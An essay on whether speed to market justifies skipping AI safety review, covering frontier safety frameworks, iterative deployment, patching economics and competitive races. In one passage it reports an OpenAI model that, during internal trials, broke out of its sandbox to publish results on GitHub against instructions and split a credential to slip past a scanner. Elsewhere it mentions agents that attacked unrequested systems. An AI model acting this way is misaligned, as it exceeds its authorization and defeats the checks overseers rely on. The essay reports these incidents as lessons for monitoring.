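# Speed to Market and Safety Review in AI Companies: Does Pressure to Be First Justify Skipping Internal Review?

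## How an AI company decides to release a model

AI companies train general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sell access to them. A company that releases a model early can win customers, money and talent before its competitors do. Most leading companies have also promised to check new models for serious dangers before releasing them to the public. These checks take time, so they can conflict with the aim of releasing early. When they do, nearly everyone who decides which takes priority works for the company.

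Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level requires. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, identifies such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

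OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example to follow from start to finish because it names who recommends, who decides and who oversees. The version described here dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August the company decided to rewrite it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI had come to regard the original as obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

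### The thresholds

The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It excludes political persuasion, for example, which other company policies cover. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it introduces a new danger with no ready precedent.

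| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a person with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a biological agent from start to finish without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or invents and runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
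| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer for each of them would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for months on end |

OpenAI's framework prohibits deploying a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to sell it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, so the framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had. No OpenAI model was rated Critical at the time. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

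### From the end of training to a recommendation

Before selling a new frontier model, OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. These tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous capability, and OpenAI decides in advance what score indicates that the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software they have, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

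OpenAI says it automates its tests because it now releases better models more often and the tests have to keep up. It uses slower methods, "deep dives" such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, when someone decides that the automated results need backing up. So the pace of release has already shaped the ordinary review before any particular launch date is considered.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. Test scores alone don't decide the finding, because the group also weighs how good the tests were. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet Californian and European law, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because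 it could not rule that out.

Outside testers may come in at this point. The 2025 framework provides for them only if OpenAI judges that the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper argues for giving evaluators something closer to an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. OpenAI has started to try this, announcing pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

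If the model is over a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each to a safeguard, and give evidence on how well the safeguard works and how much risk remains. A safeguard might be training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, or restricting its riskiest abilities to vetted customers. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, which is reasonable for a small update but much less so for a model with new abilities.

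The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. It also considers what rivals have already released when weighing the risk, and a separate clause on rivals' conduct lets OpenAI lower its requirements under stated conditions. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible instruction for a committee in a business, but it also means the committee has to treat disruption as a drawback.

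### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on whether to release a model and can accept any remaining risk. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The framework explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

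The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the chief executive, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the board to approve a launch beforehand, so a chief executive may release a model against the group's advice unless the directors learn of it and step in. Employees can help expose such a decision by asking for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and by reporting suspected violations.

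OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a model, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The framework also commits the company to publishing its reasons for major releases, though it may redact or summarise them.

### The gates OpenAI added in 2026

The 2025 framework concentrates on the moment before public release. But Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, starts earlier in the process. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review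 before the model moves from one stage to the next.

At the first gate, the model leaves the closed research environment and employees begin using it for ordinary work. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI calls the move a major change in risk. Before the move, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor its behaviour. They also replay records of real programming work to see how it tends to act. Filters to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons are already running at this point, in the same form the public will get.

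Staff use also serves as a test, because OpenAI learns how the model behaves in real work and considers this when deciding whether to release it. At the second gate, before the public launch, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and another round of automated attacks on the safeguards, and the most capable models also undergo outside testing. Staff also review the alarms that monitoring raised during staff use. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or cancel the release.

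This review is fuller than the one in the 2025 framework, but its authority looks much the same. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, with oversight from the board's committee. That leaves the group in a weaker position than if the company needed its approval.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes Claude, works under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The policy's main instrument is the Risk Report, in which the company argues whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Under version 2, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under version 3, if the company goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the existing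 risk, the report also needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. GovAI presents this as an extra step for special cases, which implies that management still decides on ordinary releases. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet (Google, 2026). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, no model goes into broad use until an internal body has approved a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for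 a stated use. A critical reading, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as something the company is still building towards. OpenAI separates advice from the decision, which one person makes. None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent for a normal launch.

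### What "skipping review" can mean

Speed to market is the time from having a working model or product to offering it to customers. Companies care about it partly because they hope for a first-mover advantage, which is lasting profit or market share that comes from entering first rather than from having a better product. Internal safety review is a company's own check, before release, of what a system could do wrong and whether its safeguards suffice. It includes everything from the automated tests to the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and it ends in a recommendation or a decision.

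When critics accuse a company of skipping review, they may mean any of five things. The examples are invented.

- Omitting it. The company's rules call for a biological-weapons test on every new model, and it releases one without running the test.
- Shortening it. Testers had six weeks with the last model and get five days with this one.
- Narrowing its scope. Testers examine the model as a chatbot, and the company launches it with the power to browse the web and run programs.
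- Overruling it. The safety committee advises against release, and the chief executive releases the model anyway.
- Rewriting its rules. A week before launch, the company changes its policy so that a model it labels an "update" no longer needs a review.

Only omission, which means releasing a model without the review that the company's own rules require, is skipping in the strict sense. OpenAI's 2025 framework forbids omission for the models it covers. It sets no minimum number of days for any stage, so a very short review can comply. Narrowing may or may not comply, depending on whether the launch counts as a covered one, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Leadership is expressly allowed to overrule the group, and can also rewrite the rules after the group advises on the changes. A company could therefore do all four of the other things and truthfully say that it had followed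 its framework. A start-up that never wrote any rules cannot skip a review in the strict sense, though it may well release a product that nobody has checked.

Shortening and narrowing the review are also the easiest to drift into, because the review comes late in the schedule. If training or product work overruns and the announcement date doesn't move, the lost days come out of the remaining work, which is mostly safety work. Some of that work cannot start much sooner, because outside testers need something close to the final model and nobody can measure how well a safeguard holds up while engineers are still changing it. A bad result in the last week is worse than a slow one, since the company then has to fix the problem and test again. By that time it has paid for the training and perhaps told customers when to expect the product. It can estimate how much money another week's delay would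 cost, but not what the extra testing would find.

OpenAI's rules ease this problem a little. Staff start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding, and the check before employees can use a model means some testing happens when a launch may still be some way off. The framework also has a fast track, but OpenAI wrote it to respond to sudden dangers, not to speed up product launches. The last outside tests, the final check of the safeguards and the recommendation still come at the end, when delay is most expensive.

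People disagree about whether speed or safety review should give way when the two conflict. Supporters of iterative deployment want companies to release successive systems to the public and use what they learn from each to make the next safer. Others argue that a careful company that holds back lets less careful ones take the lead. Some disagree with both groups and insist that review comes first whatever rivals do, because much of the damage from a bad release falls on people other than the company and its customers, which is called external harm. Still others want rules that bind every competitor, because they fear a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because the others do and all end up worse off. They doubt that any company acting alone can sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing development or release so that safety work can keep up.

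## The case for releasing early and fixing problems afterwards

Supporters of iterative deployment think a company discovers a system's flaws mainly by letting people use it, so a careful release can add more safety than a few more weeks of internal testing. OpenAI has publicly defended this position since at least 2023. In *Our principles* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman counts it among the most important things the company has worked out.

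Start-ups use a cruder version of this argument. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, tells founders that if they aren't embarrassed by the first version of their product, they launched too late. That advice is mostly about finding out what customers want before the money runs out, whereas OpenAI's more ambitious claim is about safety.

### Four reasons to release early

Testers only try what they think of. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. After release, a company that runs the system on its own servers can watch for abuse and build safeguards against what people actually do.

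OpenAI also thinks society copes better with many small advances in AI than with one large one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends deploying weaker systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, so that society has more than one chance to get it right. Governments and the public can then try the technology and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, says OpenAI used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, earlier systems would teach us little about the dangerous one. OpenAI now expects steady improvement, in which case the current system is the best guide to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

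Another argument for early release is that OpenAI expects wider use of AI to do good on the whole, so people go without that help for every week of delay.

Finally, the company can usually fix mistakes remotely. Most AI products run on the developer's servers, so the developer can add a filter or restore the previous version for every user at once. OpenAI restored the previous version of ChatGPT in April 2025 after an update made it overly flattering.

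The four reasons support a shorter or narrower internal safety review, with serious monitoring after release to make up for it. They don't justify releasing untested models, and OpenAI hasn't claimed that they do. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training had finished, and it said in 2023 that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. To justify skipping review, a supporter would have to show that users will find nearly everything the review would have found, and soon enough to matter.

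### When cheap patches favour an early release

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) worked out part of this argument for ordinary software. *Sell First, Fix Later* models a firm that can either remove bugs before launch or launch sooner and patch them afterwards. A patch is a fixed cost, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch costs $300,000 to write and nothing to send out. The fix costs $30 per customer with ten thousand customers and three cents per customer with ten million. By contrast, a kettle maker with a faulty switch might pay $20 for every kettle it recalls, however many it has sold.

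The bigger the market, the more sense it makes for a software firm to sell a buggier product early and repair it later. Releasing early gives the firm extra weeks of sales and its customers extra weeks of use. A firm that has invested heavily in patching can also enter the market sooner.

The 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* supports the case for speed better than anything in OpenAI's posts. It finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One explanation is that customers gain more from early release than the firm can charge them for, so the firm gives that gain too little weight. The 2003 version adds a second firm and finds that the firm with the more valuable product enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers are still better off because they can use it sooner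 and get better support.

The result is persuasive for a word processor. Buyers who expect bugs can pay less, so the firm bears much of the damage its bugs do. *Patching the Cloud* extends the model to software that vendors run on their own servers, as they do with most chatbots, and starts from the fact that these vendors bear an even larger share of the cost of defects. But a person defrauded with a chatbot's help was never a customer and has no price to negotiate. The patching model applies to AI only if the company learns of a fault and releases a fix before the fault does much damage, and if the damage falls mostly on people whose business the company could lose.

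### How well the reasons hold up

The best recent evidence for learning from use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. During a limited trial within the company, the model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not captured. Staff told it to post some results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two to get past the scanner and then rejoined the pieces. OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then let staff use the model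 again.

This is a success for iterative deployment, but it came from a small, supervised release to employees. The GitHub failure turned up during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI didn't need a public launch to learn any of this. Economic modelling of a related choice, when businesses should adopt AI, also favours starting small. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) finds that a limited pilot beats both waiting and committing fully when a firm has enough to learn from experience.

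Companies also find some faults much more easily than others once a model is in use. Users complain about a rude or useless answer, but someone using the model to plan a crime tries not to attract attention. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own computers and the company can't see what they do with it.

In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from what came before. Altman expects new behaviours to become harder to predict as the technology advances, which makes Trager's worry more serious. Altman also says that society needs time to adjust to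 each level of capability. That is a reason to start releasing early and leave decent gaps between releases, and it counts against cutting three weeks from the gap between two models.

How much people lose when a release is delayed depends on what else they can use. If a rival sells something nearly as good, most customers will manage. The case for early release is stronger for models that help people defend themselves. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while the volunteers who maintain free software probably can't. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed rates, sophisticated attackers get a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43, so restriction leaves the attackers ahead. But open release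 also equips casual criminals who had no substitute, and each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some set of assumptions.

Defenders may not benefit much from an AI model that everyone gets on the same day. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws in which a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, send it out and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only needs a working attack. Giving both sides the same AI model leaves the attacker with less to do. Giving it to defenders first provides a useful head start, and in the paper's analysis this is also the best choice for the laboratory. That analysis assumes the laboratory weighs the defenders' whole welfare against the cost of delay, and a real company would probably give their welfare less weight. The paper also reports that Mozilla used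 early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Early access for defenders can therefore capture much of the benefit while the public launch waits.

The case for releasing early is weakest when it relies on remote repair, which works well for software on the company's own servers but less well for software on other people's computers. In 2017 Microsoft fixed a critical Windows flaw two months before the WannaCry attack, which still hit more than 200,000 computers because so many users hadn't installed the fix. Published model weights are even harder to repair, because the developer may have no way to make users install an update, and users can remove the safeguards. Commey therefore adds a one-off cost to open release for harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI also makes an exception for published weights, saying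 that before sharing them, a developer should consider how a malicious user could modify the model.

Even a company that plans to go slowly can lose control of the schedule. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Companies also have reasons to publish weights besides learning from the release. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability or someone else did. One attraction, he wrote, was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced it.

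Hosting a model doesn't let a company undo harm. It can close a fraudster's account and block the trick he used, but his victims have already lost their money, and anyone who got dangerous instructions still has them. OpenAI's GitHub leak was a harmless example. The company took the post down quickly, but other people and a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, had already read it and used the method in their own work.

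### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

The dispute over the history of iterative deployment goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and declined to release in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. The company instead published a version about 8% of the full size. It called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it published a version about a quarter of the full size, shared the larger versions with selected researchers, and called the approach "staged release". It released a half-size version in August and the full model in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society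 adapt.

OpenAI and outside researchers studied GPT-2's risks in the nine months before the full model's release. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

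In its 2025 post, OpenAI used GPT-2 as the example of its old way of thinking. The company said it had treated a weak system with "outsized caution" because it believed AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Nolan reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and co-written the 2019 announcement, publicly objected. Brundage said the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because the company released the model in increments and shared what it learned each time. He also said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

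The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The announcement gives ordinary misuse, not a coming leap to AGI, as the reason for caution. The evidence is weaker for his view that the whole release was incremental from the start. In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss the strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described May's staged plan as a revision of OpenAI's position. OpenAI's later account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), slightly simplifies this history by presenting staging as the choice from the beginning. Altman has since conceded part of Brundage's point. He still calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment.

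Brundage cared less about the history than about the burden of proof he thought the post set up, under which people who raise concerns look alarmist and need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this very dangerous for advanced systems. It is also hard to reconcile with the case for iterative deployment. If laboratory tests miss much of what goes wrong, safety staff will often be unable to prove a danger before release, and clean test results are weak evidence of safety.

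OpenAI has since moved towards the opposite rule, at least in writing. In September 2026 it said that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

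### Weighing a delay against a review

Neither burden of proof says how long a particular review should last. For that, one can compare what the review is likely to prevent with what the wait costs. Harm that the company could reverse after release doesn't count, because skipping the review would not make it permanent. That gives a simple rule:

Value of the review = chance that it catches a serious fault × harm the fault would do × share of the harm that nobody could undo later

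The review is worth the delay if this value exceeds the cost of waiting. A company looking only at its own finances counts just the harm it would bear itself, such as through lawsuits or lost customers. Commey similarly describes a private laboratory's aim as profit minus the share of harm the laboratory bears. A calculation for society as a whole includes all the harm, but leaves out sales that merely move from one company to another, since those customers still get a product.

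The numbers in this example are invented. A four-week review would cost a company $80m in lost profit. It has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would do $1bn of harm. The company could undo half of that harm after release, so the review is worth 5% of the other $500m, or $25m, to society. The company bears 20% of the harm, so the review is worth $5m to it. Rivals would pick up 90% of the company's lost sales, so the delay would cost society about $8m.

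| | Half the harm can be undone | None can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the review to the company | $5m | $10m |
| Cost of the delay to the company | $80m | $80m |
| Value of the review to everyone | $25m | $50m |
| Cost of the delay to society | $8m | $8m |

The company gains $75m by skipping the review, while society loses $17m. If nothing can be undone, society's loss rises to $42m and the company still gains $70m. Even a careful company that calculates correctly could therefore skip the review. Making it pay for all the harm wouldn't be enough to change this, because the review would then be worth at most $50m to the company, less than the $80m it would lose by doing the review. Most of that $80m loss comes from customers who would go to a competitor.

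A supporter of early release can fairly argue that the $8m cost to society is too low, because people often get more out of a product than they pay for it, and release would also have taught the company something. But those extra benefits would have to raise the cost above $25m, about three times the figure here, to justify skipping the review. The share of sales that goes to rivals matters more. If no one else sold anything similar, society would lose the full $80m, and releasing at once would be better for everyone, even if none of the harm could be reversed. If half the harm is reversible, the review is worthwhile for society only if rivals pick up more than about 69% of the lost sales. If none is reversible, the threshold falls to 38%. How much a company loses by coming second is therefore a central question for both sides.

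A company can usually choose to release partway through a four-week review. Suppose the first week of testing accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points, and the later weeks for 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Each week costs society $2m. If half the harm is reversible, the first week is worth $15m and the last only $1.25m, so the company should test for three weeks and then release. If none of the harm can be undone, the last week is worth $2.5m, so the company should test for all four. For the company itself, even the first week costs more than it returns, at $20m for a benefit of $3m.

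The rule works least well for the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. If a review has a one in ten thousand chance of catching a fault that would do $1 trillion of permanent harm, it is worth $100m to society, more than the whole $80m. But the owners of a company worth $50bn can't lose more than $50bn, so the review is worth at most $5m to them. No team of testers can tell a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a million, and at one in a million the review would be worth only $1m to society.

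## The case that holding back hands the lead to less careful rivals

In the four-week example, rivals mattered only because impatient customers could go to them. Some people who take AI's dangers seriously think this leaves out the most important fact about rivals, which is that some are less careful. If a careful company waits and a careless one doesn't, the careless one gains customers, money and influence.

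1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part.
2. Whoever leads shapes the industry's standards, government policy and safety research.
3. A careful company that slows down loses that position to less careful ones.
4. Its restraint therefore raises the total risk.

A person can accept that a delay would make the company's own model safer and still think the delay is a mistake, because the argument is about the overall safety of all companies' models.

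### Anthropic's reasons for joining the race

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account of this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. He and his co-founders thought a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's models by publishing safety techniques for others to adopt and showing that responsible practices were affordable.

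Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and his best example is hiring. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

He also admits that although a leading company has more influence in raising others' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the method also works to some extent for companies that are behind, and that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

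There is decent evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. OpenAI writes in its framework that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which dangers to track. But Anthropic was well behind OpenAI commercially in 2023, and Meta wasn't leading either. A company evidently needs to be a serious competitor to have this influence, but it doesn't need to be first.

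### Democracies and China

The same argument can be made about countries. Amodei made it in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to suppress because it needs little more than data and computing power. If every company in the democracies agreed to stop, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to stop them. He therefore called even a substantial slowdown untenable.

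Amodei changed his mind about slowing down within the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he first asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, which would bind rivals as well. Then in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. By then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But he wanted companies in democracies to slow down together, and in November he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

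Amodei's opponents now use the China argument against him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down even by agreement. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too, and why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, we should assume the United States would still control it.

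That last question is the hardest for Amodei, because he also fears losing control of AI. A lead in building systems that nobody can control would give a democracy little protection. Bauschard's questions count against seeking an overwhelming advantage, but they don't show that a democracy could safely fall far behind.

The China argument also has little to do with most launch dates. A model in its last weeks of testing already exists, and its developer's staff may be using it for research. If one American company launches three weeks late while another sells something similar, the country's lead hardly changes. A public launch can even help foreign developers, who can train their own models on the released model's answers. A delay matters more if it lasts long enough to deprive the company of revenue needed to train its next model.

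### OpenAI's clause on rivals' conduct

OpenAI included this argument in section 4.3 of its April 2025 framework, under the heading "Marginal risk". Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists in the world. In the scenario the section covers, a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, which could raise the general danger so much that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less.

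OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so it isn't enough to fear that a rival might do it. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that one area of capability, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

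Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous biology requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 60%, but not to 45%, and it couldn't weaken its safeguards against hacking. It would also have to argue that people who want such help can already get it from the rival, so the weaker filter adds little risk.

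OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it lets the least careful company determine how far OpenAI may go. A third developer with a similar clause could then treat OpenAI's 60% as the new standard and settle just above it. The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

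The clause doesn't allow OpenAI to skip testing. To use it, OpenAI would have to know how dangerous its own model is, how well both companies' safeguards work and how much the change would add to the total risk. That would probably take more review than an ordinary launch does.

The 2025 text appears to be the latest published version, so the clause still formally applies. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* shows that OpenAI was still judging Astra by the framework's Critical threshold in August 2026. But the planned rewrite could change or remove the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power to improve them, and this kind of disadvantage makes such a clause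 attractive.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. GovAI notes that later versions, up to 2.2, also included this promise. It applied regardless of what other companies were doing.

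Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. For AI that can dramatically speed up AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and pursue ambitious security projects. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

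The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The first three rows below come from the appendix, and the last row shows the case it omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
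| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed the rivals' reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
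| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | Only its own safety plans | No |

The last row is the situation in the argument about careless rivals. Anthropic has since narrowed the gap a little by stating, in a later version of the policy, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. That is a statement of intent, and it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

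If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must explain that decision in its Risk Report. There, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with those of competitors, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

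### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that nobody would have been better off if Anthropic had stopped training its models.

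Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build alone, and a RAND report described the highest standard of security against state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

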